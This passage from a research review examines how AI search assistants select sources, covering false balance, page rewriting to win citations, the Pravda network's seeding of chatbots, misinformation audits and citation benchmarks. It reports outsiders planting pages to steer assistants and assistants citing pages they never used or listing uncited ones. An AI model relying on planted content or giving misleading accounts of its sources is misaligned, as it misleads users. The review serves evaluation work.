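| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance barely helped, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's score worse. The researchers suggest that the measure may be partly responsible, because it can count two conflicting claims when a report attributes opposite findings to different sources, even though the reader has seen both sides.

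The measure has a problem similar to the quota's, because it doesn't account for how many sources take each side. If 17 studies find that a treatment works and three find that it doesn't, the measure counts "the treatment works" as conflicting, just as it would if the studies were split ten to ten. A companion measure distinguishes the two cases by recording the share of sources that contradict each claim. Both measures treat every source as equally reliable.

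*ConflictScore* also reports one of the few tests of whether pointing out disagreement makes answers more accurate. Four models used ten documents from Google to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers then told each model which conflicts the measure had found and asked it to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points across the four models.

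Without a second attempt, a prompt that encouraged careful use of the evidence raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Some of the extra gain may have come from answering twice. The test questions have known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about contested questions.

Telling a model that its sources conflict can also lead it to follow the majority of them. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After being told about the conflict, it answered that chewing it is illegal too, because several documents said so.

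### How common is false balance?

There is less evidence about how often assistants give a weak position too much space. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which Tiller and colleagues looked for false balance in medical answers. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

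The raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. But the half of answers rated problematic also includes inaccurate or incomplete ones, so it isn't a rate of false balance. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which probably made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use.

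A sceptical user might push a model into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, using three small open-weight models without web search. When users expressed strong doubt about climate science, the models didn't start treating it as an open debate. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus, Qwen 2.5 7B asserted it somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B barely changed.

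Llama became slightly less assertive when correcting vaccine myths, so its resistance on climate change didn't extend to every subject. Cheon measured these changes mainly by counting certain kinds of wording, which is a rough guide to what an answer communicates. Still, the results suggest that a doubtful user is not enough to produce false balance in these models. They don't show what would happen if a quota made the same models answer from an evenly split set of documents.

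### Choosing a standard for each question

The right standard for an answer depends on why its sources disagree. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to judge each document and sort the conflict into one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories before answering. Training raised the models' scores for refusing when the documents were insufficient from at most 0.43 out of 1 to at least 0.83. When an agent has found too little to judge either side, changing how much space each side gets will not fix the answer.

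Giving each position equal space is defensible when the disagreement is about values and there are a few widely held positions. It is also a reasonable fallback when the evidence is close to evenly divided, but then dividing space in proportion to the evidence gives the same result.

Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence is the best standard for factual questions on which the agent can find and assess the main studies. Examples include whether paracetamol works better than a placebo and what fasting does for people with type 2 diabetes. A good systematic review makes this standard much easier to apply. The minority view should get enough space for the reader to understand why some studies disagree.

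Expert opinion is a better guide when the evidence is too technical or extensive for the agent to assess and the experts' position is well documented, as with the causes of climate change. It is a weaker guide in fields where specialists haven't settled on an explanation, such as high-temperature superconductivity. It also has little special authority on what a society should do once the facts are known.

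Many questions need more than one standard. *ConflictScore* reports asking Perplexity in September 2025, "Should we all get vaccinated?" Perplexity answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies, although some of the documents it had retrieved did. A classifier might label those documents as opposing vaccination, even though they don't dispute the recommendation for most people. A quota would then give them as much space as the general recommendation.

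An agent could handle this question about vaccines better by splitting it up. It could use systematic reviews and medical bodies to answer whether vaccines are safe and who should avoid them. If the user also wants to know whether governments should make vaccination compulsory, the agent could run a separate search for the main positions and give them roughly equal space.

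## How easily can outsiders change which sources are chosen?

An agent that searches for every side of a question can still find only pages that someone has published. Companies want assistants to recommend their products, and some governments want assistants to repeat their version of events. Both can publish pages for assistants to find. Even accurate pages can shift an answer if the set is one-sided.

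### Why scarce coverage matters more than volume

Suppose an outsider publishes three pages on a subject, and an agent then reads five pages picked at random from all those on the subject. If 97 other pages exist, the agent has an 86% chance of reading none of the outsider's. If only two others exist, the agent reads all five pages, including the outsider's three. To make up 60% of the pages when 97 others exist, the outsider would need about 146.

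The difference is even larger with real search engines because they don't pick at random. Authority signals usually put established pages ahead of new ones on a well-covered subject, but a subject with almost no coverage may have nothing better to put first, as with Germain's page about hot-dog-eating journalists.

Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject that good sources barely cover. An invented subject is an extreme case, because only its inventor has written about it. SEE Check describes a disease that Osmanović Thunström made up to test AI systems. The systems treated it as real, and a medical paper later cited it.

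### Writing pages for AI engines

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or rewriting pages so that AI engines cite them more often or more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023) and reported that the technique could increase a page's visibility by up to 40%.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of the five, and measured the share of the answer's words credited to that page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Adding quotations worked best, raising the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

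The model always received the rewritten page, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would find it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, separates the steps like this:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

Suppose an assistant always searches, retrieves a page half the time, and cites it in 20% of those cases. The page is then cited in 10% of answers. If rewriting the page raises the chance of citation after retrieval to 28% but lowers the chance of retrieval to 35%, the page is cited in 9.8% of answers, slightly fewer than before.

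Later tests found much smaller benefits. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods on six kinds of content. Only three of the 54 combinations clearly helped with GPT-4o mini, all in product recommendations, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Moving a page to the top of the model's input had a much larger effect. On web questions, it moved the page's citation up by 0.87 places on average, compared with 0.10 for the best rewriting method. The gains in product recommendations also shrank as more sellers used the same method. *C-SEO Bench* measured how early the model cited a page, not how many words of the answer were about that page, so its results don't directly contradict the original ones.

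*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, including a search over 171,003 web documents. On average across ten methods, rewriting a page's main text lowered its chance of being cited from 50% to 47%, and its chance of reaching the top 20 search results from 58% to 53%. These searches used BM25, which penalises a page for replacing common words with rare ones. With an embedding retriever, that chance fell only from 68% to 66%.

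That test was somewhat biased against rewriting because the researchers chose only pages already in the final ten, so a rewrite could push a page out of that group but couldn't bring a new one in. Even so, a method that Kim and colleagues designed for each stage of the search raised the chance of citation to 58%. *E-GEO* (2025) found that systematically optimised rewrites of product listings beat all fifteen hand-written methods it tested. The original advice seems to work poorly outside its first experiment, but optimisation can still work, at least in test systems.

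The best evidence from deployed models comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which collected 158,099 answers over 90 days from models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Most of the questions were about home internet in the United States, and the rest were about specialist business software. In the home internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions, which GEO advisers often recommend, received 18.1% more citations. The difference disappeared in comparisons between pages on the same website (−3.4%, which could be chance). Websites that are popular for other reasons tend to use such blocks more.

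Pages that closely matched the wording or meaning of people's questions received more citations than others on the same site. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a site, while how often its search retrieved a page and how high the page ranked explained 32%. An outsider would struggle to predict those searches. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's model the same question twice in a day, the two sets of search queries overlapped by only 2.7%, and the cited pages by 15%.

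These are correlations, and they come from small models accessed through an API. Chen and Koudas also run the monitoring platform that collected the data, and the questions were written for organisations that use it. Still, the comparison within websites is much more convincing than the usual comparison between websites.

Their results also fit the idea that coverage matters most when it is scarce. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a small software vendor, the odds that its answer named the vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for the large internet providers. The model could already name the large companies without relying on any page.

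### The Pravda network

The best-known large-scale attempt to influence assistants is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is about 10,000 a day. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. The articles could reach a model through its training data or a live search.

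In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that all ten repeated some of the claims and seven cited the network's articles. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated a false claim.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% (34) referred to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", a form of false balance.

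Alyukov and colleagues counted 34 references to Pravda, all in answers to ten questions about obscure details. Five of those ten questions came from NewsGuard's test. The study's other three questions were about widely debunked claims, and their 96 answers contained no references to Pravda. The researchers conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the references.

The two explanations overlap more than that conclusion suggests, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will be the only source on some subjects, whether or not it planned to be. The study is fairly good evidence that sheer volume didn't let the network displace good coverage. But with only 13 questions from one day, it can't rule out that the network benefits from filling gaps.

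Both studies used prompts about claims already known to be false, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Even 8% is probably much higher than the share of everyday answers that refer to these sites. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on real conversations, which would help settle the question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees little sign so far that getting political information from AI will cause widespread damage to political knowledge.

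Counting propaganda sites can also miss errors that start elsewhere. In *Stochastic lies*, a study of three chatbots in October 2023, less than 1% of Perplexity's references went to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin, but only 64% of its answers about the war in Ukraine fully agreed with what experts had established. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may pick up a false claim from a reputable article that debunks it.

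### From 18% to 35%

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard blames web search, which led the chatbots to answer from unreliable pages instead of declining.

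The table includes two other months from the same series. The share of false claims refuted is whatever remains after the other two categories.

| Month | False claim repeated | No answer | False claim refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges. Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling. Refusing is safer than repeating a falsehood, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a claim is true.

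The rate also varies too much for two months of data to establish a trend. It rose 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. The August 2025 audit used only ten false claims, according to Euronews (2025), so one widely repeated claim can change the result noticeably. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was just over 28% by January 2026.

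Web search may still have contributed to the rise, but the audits didn't compare the same chatbots with search on and off. When Suzgun and colleagues made that comparison with questions about the day's news, search made answers far more accurate. The BBC had already published the answer to each of their questions, whereas NewsGuard asks about subjects on which false claims are spreading. Search could easily improve answers to the first kind of question and worsen answers to the second.

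Breaking news can create a temporary data void. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a false report that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the war with Israel in June 2025. Six of 11 chatbots repeated it six days after it first appeared. Two established news outlets had also published it, one with a perfect reliability score from NewsGuard, so choosing only highly rated sources wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The rate of false claims was lower in July, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests this may be because there was less breaking news. It adds that chatbots seemed to treat repetition as a sign of reliability, a weakness that also appeared in the experiments with invented facts.

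### The NPR test

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test with more encouraging results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that six chatbots were asked 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong, because Russia had shelled the monastery.

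The generated summaries above search results did worse overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on very few cases.

NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search results. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false narrative uncritically. Even with that lenient test for search pages, chatbots left the narrative entirely unchallenged less often than the pages did, but the summaries failed more often.

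It would be a mistake to conclude that chatbots improved between the 2025 audits and this one. The tests differed in several ways:

| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10 on politics, health, companies and other news | 15 from three governments or their allies |
| Ways of asking | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
| Chatbots | 10 | 6 |
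| Partly correct answers | No separate category reported | Counted as failures |
| False claims refuted | 65% | About 75% |

NPR left out the malicious prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, and this probably raised the scores. It also left out the two chatbots that did worst in August 2025, Inflection's at 57% and Perplexity at 47%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Without those two, that month's average would have been about 31% instead of 35%. NPR's strict scoring, however, lowered the scores. For example, it didn't count Meta AI's answer about a fabricated magazine story as a debunk, because the chatbot repeated the story and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Chatbots had also refuted 75% of the claims in NewsGuard's own audit a year earlier, in July 2025.

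Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to apply the measured rate to all answers, but people do ask about false stories while those stories are spreading.

The quality of the available sources also seems to matter. Claude's answers that failed to debunk a narrative cited state-aligned sites more often than those that succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or a lack of good coverage may have led it both to cite them and to fail to debunk the narrative. In a working paper cited by NPR, Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

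Publishing a correction helps only if the assistant finds and uses it. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake content circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it published articles about this material.

### Scarcity by language

A subject can have plenty of reliable coverage in one language and very little in another. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found that ten leading chatbots failed on more than half of the questions in Russian and in Chinese, counting refusals as failures, and repeated more false claims in both languages than in English.

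Governments can also create this scarcity by suppressing pages. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the law suppresses material that contradicts the official account. An agent that searches in Russian may therefore find many pages that agree because publishing a different view is illegal. NPR asked all its questions in English, so its results don't show how well the chatbots it tested would handle this problem.

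## How should an agent's source selection be evaluated?

A planted page affects an answer only if a search returns it, the agent reads it and the model relies on it. Checking only the citations would miss a false page that the agent read but didn't cite. If a test grades only the answers, there is no way to tell whether a correct one came from careful research or a lucky guess. The main published tests each cover part of this process, and they sometimes rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

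### Scoring the cited pages

SourceBench, the benchmark that Jin and colleagues also used for their search-tool swap, scores the pages themselves. Its 100 questions cover shopping, fact-checking, debates, everyday queries from Quora and two-article questions from HotpotQA. The researchers put them to eight language models, three AI search tools and Google, and collected 3,996 sources. A language model then gave each page 1 to 5 points for relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, transparent ownership, a named author, the site's authority and a clear layout. The first three count for more:

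score = 20 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + sum of the other five] / 9.5

GPT-5's sources scored 89.1 out of 100 and Grok 4.1 Fast's scored 83.4. The other ten systems fell between 78.3 and 81.8, so close together that their order means little. Google came seventh, although its pages were slightly more relevant than GPT-5's.

These scores can expose anonymous, outdated or ad-filled pages, but they are a weak test of truth. A page gets full marks for accuracy if it supports its claims with primary sources, and three points if its claims are plausible but lack evidence. Government and university sites automatically get five points for authority. A page from 2012 can get five points for freshness if its site recorded an update in 2025.

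Two graduate students graded 45 pages to check the automatic scores. The paper says the scores were within 0.5 points of the students' on every criterion, but its table shows larger average errors for relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness (0.91). The researchers also took the examples in the scoring model's instructions from those 45 pages, so the model's errors on new pages are probably larger.

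### Rating the websites

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues rated whole websites. They asked four assistants about 100 claims from fact-checking articles, using six prompts for each claim. Three prompts presented the user as a sceptic who wanted to check the claim, and three as someone who believed it.

Most of the ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that rates news sites. The researchers added other categories, such as government sites, which they counted as credible. The credibility rate is the share of rated sources that are at least "mostly factual", and the non-credibility rate is the share with low ratings. They also split each answer into claims and had a model check whether the cited pages supported each claim.

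| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Claims with any support | Claims with credible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

The user's beliefs made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for sceptics and 2.7% for believers, and Perplexity's share of credible sources was 86.3% for both.

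A low rate of non-credible citations can still affect many users. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but 15% of its chats cited at least one disinformation site, partly because it cited about 20 sources per chat. In Qwen Chat answers that cited non-credible sources, those sources supported around 60% of the factual claims.

Combining credibility ratings with support is the study's best feature, but the two measures are sometimes inconsistent. On health claims, 77.3% of Qwen Chat's statements had support from some source and 80.8% had support from a credible one. The second figure can't be higher than the first if both cover the same statements, so either the calculations differed or the judging model gave inconsistent verdicts on the same statement.

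### Checking citations against their pages

DeepTRACE, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, checks whether an answer's sources support it, regardless of their reputation. One table records which sources each statement cites, and another records which sources support it. In the paper's example, an answer has six relevant statements, and no listed source supports one of them, so 17% are unsupported. Four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 57%. The answer could have made ten accurate citations but made only four, so its citation thoroughness is 40%.

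In August 2025, 12.5% of the relevant statements in GPT-5's deep research reports had no support in their listed sources, compared with 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. GPT-5 cited every source it listed, while You.com's deep research left 66.3% of its listed sources uncited, which can make an answer look better researched than it is.

Perplexity's result, that 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, is hard to believe. Its average report had about seven relevant statements and six citations, and 58% of its citations were accurate. If the result is right, nearly all of those accurate citations must have been attached to irrelevant statements. A scoring error seems at least as likely.

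DeepTRACE also measures how many of the listed sources an answer needs to support its statements. If two independent trials support the same claim, only one counts as necessary, so a low score can indicate either padding or useful confirmation.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, also consider whether a type of source suits the subject. A wiki or forum gets five points for a programming question and one for a medical question. They tested ten models on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and analysed 761,495 citations. Of these, 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable type of source and 30.6% misrepresented the source.

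A single quality score would hide whether a model chooses unsuitable types of sources or misrepresents what its sources say, and these two problems often affected different models. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. A Claude Haiku model chose an unsuitable type in 30.1% and misrepresented the source in 12.3%.

The researchers couldn't retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of the citations. Forums and blogs were especially likely to block them, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher. Judging sources by type is also crude, because a patient forum is a poor source on whether fasting is safe with diabetes but a good one on how patients cope with it.

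*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes a test in which the right source was known in advance. Researchers gave each of eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. In its 200 answers, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

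This test can show when a tool credits a republished copy instead of the original. But few people ask an assistant to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once, in February 2025. They also chose excerpts that Google could already trace, so the test can't fairly compare these tools with Google.

Broken links are easy to detect automatically. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks for them and also tests relevance and factual support. It reports that factual support was the hardest of the three for the 14 models tested.

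### What the tests miss

The table compares these tests on five possible failures. "Page scores" refers to SourceBench, "site ratings" to the study by Vykopal and colleagues, "citation checks" to DeepTRACE, "source types" to *Verified Misguidance* and "article tracing" to the Tow Center's test.

| Failure | Page scores | Site ratings | Citation checks | Source types | Article tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
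| Citing a content farm | Yes | If rated | No | Depends on subject | No |
| Misreporting a good page | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citing a copy of an article | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repeating an official page's error | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| Never finding the best evidence | No | No | No | No | No |

The last failure may be the most serious, and none of the tests can detect it in an ordinary question because they start from what the assistant cited or listed.

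The tests also disagree about which assistant is better:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Page quality, out of 100 | 89.1 | 78.5 |
| Rated sources that are credible | 71.4% | 86.3% |
| Claims that cited pages support | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| Relevant statements with no support | 12.5% | 97.5% |

The tests used different questions, dates and product versions, and the last row covers deep research modes. Still, either company could pick a published measure on which its product does better, so a single score is poor evidence that one assistant chooses better sources in general.

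### Unrated sites and disputed ratings

Rating bodies cover only a small part of the web. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found MBFC ratings for 20.8% of the sites in ordinary search results and 18.7% of those in Google's AI Overviews. Suppose an assistant cites 100 sources, and MBFC rates 20 of them and finds 18 credible. The assistant's credibility rate is 90% among rated sources, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. Vykopal and colleagues probably covered a larger share of sources in their study, because they added categories such as government sites.

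*The Role of Search Engines* (2025) found that most search results had no rating from NewsGuard, and that rated sites tended to be more popular. Dropping unrated sites therefore makes a reliability score depend partly on popularity. An individual answer may also cite very few rated sites. Zhang and colleagues found that 62% of Gemini's answers cited only one site that MBFC lists.

*Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites evidence that NewsGuard's ratings are stable over time and agree with other sets of ratings. That makes them reasonable for comparing thousands of citations. But NewsGuard rates sites, not articles, so its ratings can't establish that a particular page is right.

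Publishers and officials also contest the ratings. NewsGuard has sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the dispute to a news channel's complaint about its rating. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that an FTC investigation and an advertising merger settlement had caused the company. The case won't settle whether the ratings are accurate.

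Ratings also involve judgment. Failed fact checks make up only 40% of MBFC's factual score, and the rest depends on sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness. An evaluator should repeat the analysis with a second rating body and report whether the ranking of assistants changes.

### When the judge is a model

Nearly all these tests use language models to decide whether a page supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with human annotators 80% to 95% of the time. Some disagreements came from different standards rather than mistakes. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

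Models match human judgment much less often on difficult cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined 378 cases on which six models had disagreed and a person made the final decision. Individual models matched that person's judgment of factual support only 43% to 67% of the time.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims but also flags 10% of supported ones. If 5% of claims are really unsupported, it will flag 14%, nearly three times as many. An evaluator who knows both rates can correct the result:

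true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. To estimate those rates, people have to label a sample of the same kind of answers. Using several models doesn't remove the need for human labels. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a majority vote among models still isn't checked against known answers.

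### Citations and the pages actually used

A page can support a claim without having influenced it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce it. For example, a model might generate the date the Titanic sailed, April 10, 1912, from its training data and then cite a page that happens to give the same date.

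*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training agents to give correct answers didn't fix this. Assistants also make claims supported only by pages they retrieved but never cited.

One practical check is to remove a cited page and run the model again several times. If the answer consistently changes, the page probably mattered. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have known the answer already or found it on another page.

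### Good sources and poor answers

An evaluation should score answers as well as sources, as SourceBench's data show. GPT-4o had the fourth-best source score of the 12 systems but answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, the lowest share of any system. Judging by the percentages, SourceBench appears to have scored only about 60 answers per system, so GPT-4o's last place could be chance.

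An assistant can cite excellent pages and still present a disputed matter as settled. Jin and colleagues measured how well nine systems acknowledged the dispute when answering debate questions. The three systems with the best source scores, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gensee, had the three worst scores for acknowledging it (0.38, 0.32 and 0.23). Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 0.72, though its source score was below average.

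A high answer score doesn't show that an agent chose good sources, because the model can be right from memory after a poor search. On open questions, answer scores may not measure truth at all. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the main scores in DeepResearch Bench as covering comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, with citations scored separately. A readable, well-cited report could do well on all of these and still overstate the evidence.

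### Changing one thing at a time

Audits of finished products can find problems but rarely explain them. In an audit by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5 switched to longer thinking on its own in 58 of its 600 chats. In those chats, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The gap appeared on all five topics, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest that thinking improved reliability, which is plausible, but the claims that triggered longer thinking may also have had more official coverage. A proper test would turn thinking on and off for the same claims.

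Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. They suggest that search systems matter more than the models' abilities, but each company also trains its own models and writes its own instructions. They acknowledge that their data can't separate these causes and recommend experiments that hold the retrieved pages fixed.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes benchmarks that do something similar with a frozen collection of documents and a fixed retriever. This lets an evaluator change only the pages, or compare how different models choose from the same pool with the same retriever and search limits.

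Such experiments need many questions. Suppose a new reranker corrects 20 wrong answers but makes 10 right answers wrong on a set of 200 questions. Accuracy rises by 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the reranker may have made no difference. With the same proportions on 800 questions, the interval would run from about 2.3 to 7.7 points.

### A protocol for evaluation

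A reasonable evaluation would combine a frozen pool with a smaller test of the live product:

1. Write new questions and decide what counts as a good answer before running the agent. An agent may find the answers to a public benchmark online, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines. Include some questions with false premises and some that the pool can't answer.
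2. Build the pool with many searches that don't depend on the agent being tested. Save the full pages, group copies together, and have people label what each independent source found and how good its evidence is.
3. Run each question several times and record what the agent retrieved, opened, cited and concluded. Sharma and Suchdev recorded queries, returned sources and cited sources separately, which is a good start.
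4. Use a model to check the claims, have people label a random sample, and correct the model's error rates. Report unrated and unreadable pages as separate categories.
5. Change one part of the system and repeat the same questions. Then run some of them on the live product, because a frozen pool can't detect a change in what the search provider returns.

Commercial products may not allow the third step. Google's Gemini Deep Research gives only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found, while the publicly available Tongyi Deep Research also shows its queries and reasoning. Independent developers often don't publish enough either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

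The standard for success should depend on the question:

| Type of question | A good answer | A good set of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, such as when the Titanic sailed | Gives the right date without hedging | At least one opened page establishes the date |
| Mixed evidence, such as fasting with diabetes | Matches specialists' view of the direction and strength of the evidence, and of who is at risk | Reflects the independent studies in the pool and covers the main risks |
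| Values, such as whether humans are fundamentally good | Presents the main positions in terms their holders accept, and none as a finding | Includes a good statement of each position |

Subtopic recall can help check coverage for the last two types, but only if people first agree on a list of subtopics the answer needs to cover. Factual claims in an answer to a question of values still need the same checks as any other factual claims. If an agent says it lacks the evidence to answer, evaluators should record that separately from a wrong answer.

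### A scorecard for one invented run

Suppose a user asks whether fasting lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The frozen pool has 60 pages, which come from 40 independent sources of similar quality. Specialists have decided in advance that a good answer would describe the evidence as mixed but favourable and warn some patients about low blood sugar. The agent produces this record:

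| Stage | Pages | Independent sources | Sources that found a benefit | Sources that cover low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 60 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 8 |
| Retrieved | 20 | 12 | 9 (75%) | 2 |
| Opened | 6 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 |
| Cited | 3 | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 |
| Concluded | | | "Fasting lowers blood sugar" | Not mentioned |

The answer makes ten factual claims. The cited pages support seven, an opened but uncited page supports two more, and one has no support. Groundedness in the opened pages is 90%, but only 70% of the claims have a citation that supports them. MBFC rates only one of the three cited pages and rates it credible, so the credibility rate is 100%. Despite these scores, the answer fails because it hides the disagreement and leaves out the warning.

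The search returned a higher share of favourable sources than the pool contained, a case of evidence-selection bias. But picking 12 of the 40 sources at random would produce at least nine favourable ones about 18% of the time, so this run alone can't show that the search system is biased. The evaluator would have to repeat the search.

The missing warning is easier to explain. The agent opened a source that covered low blood sugar but left the risk out of its answer, so a better search tool might not have helped. The evaluator could next give the model the same four sources, tell it to report risks, and see whether the warning appears.
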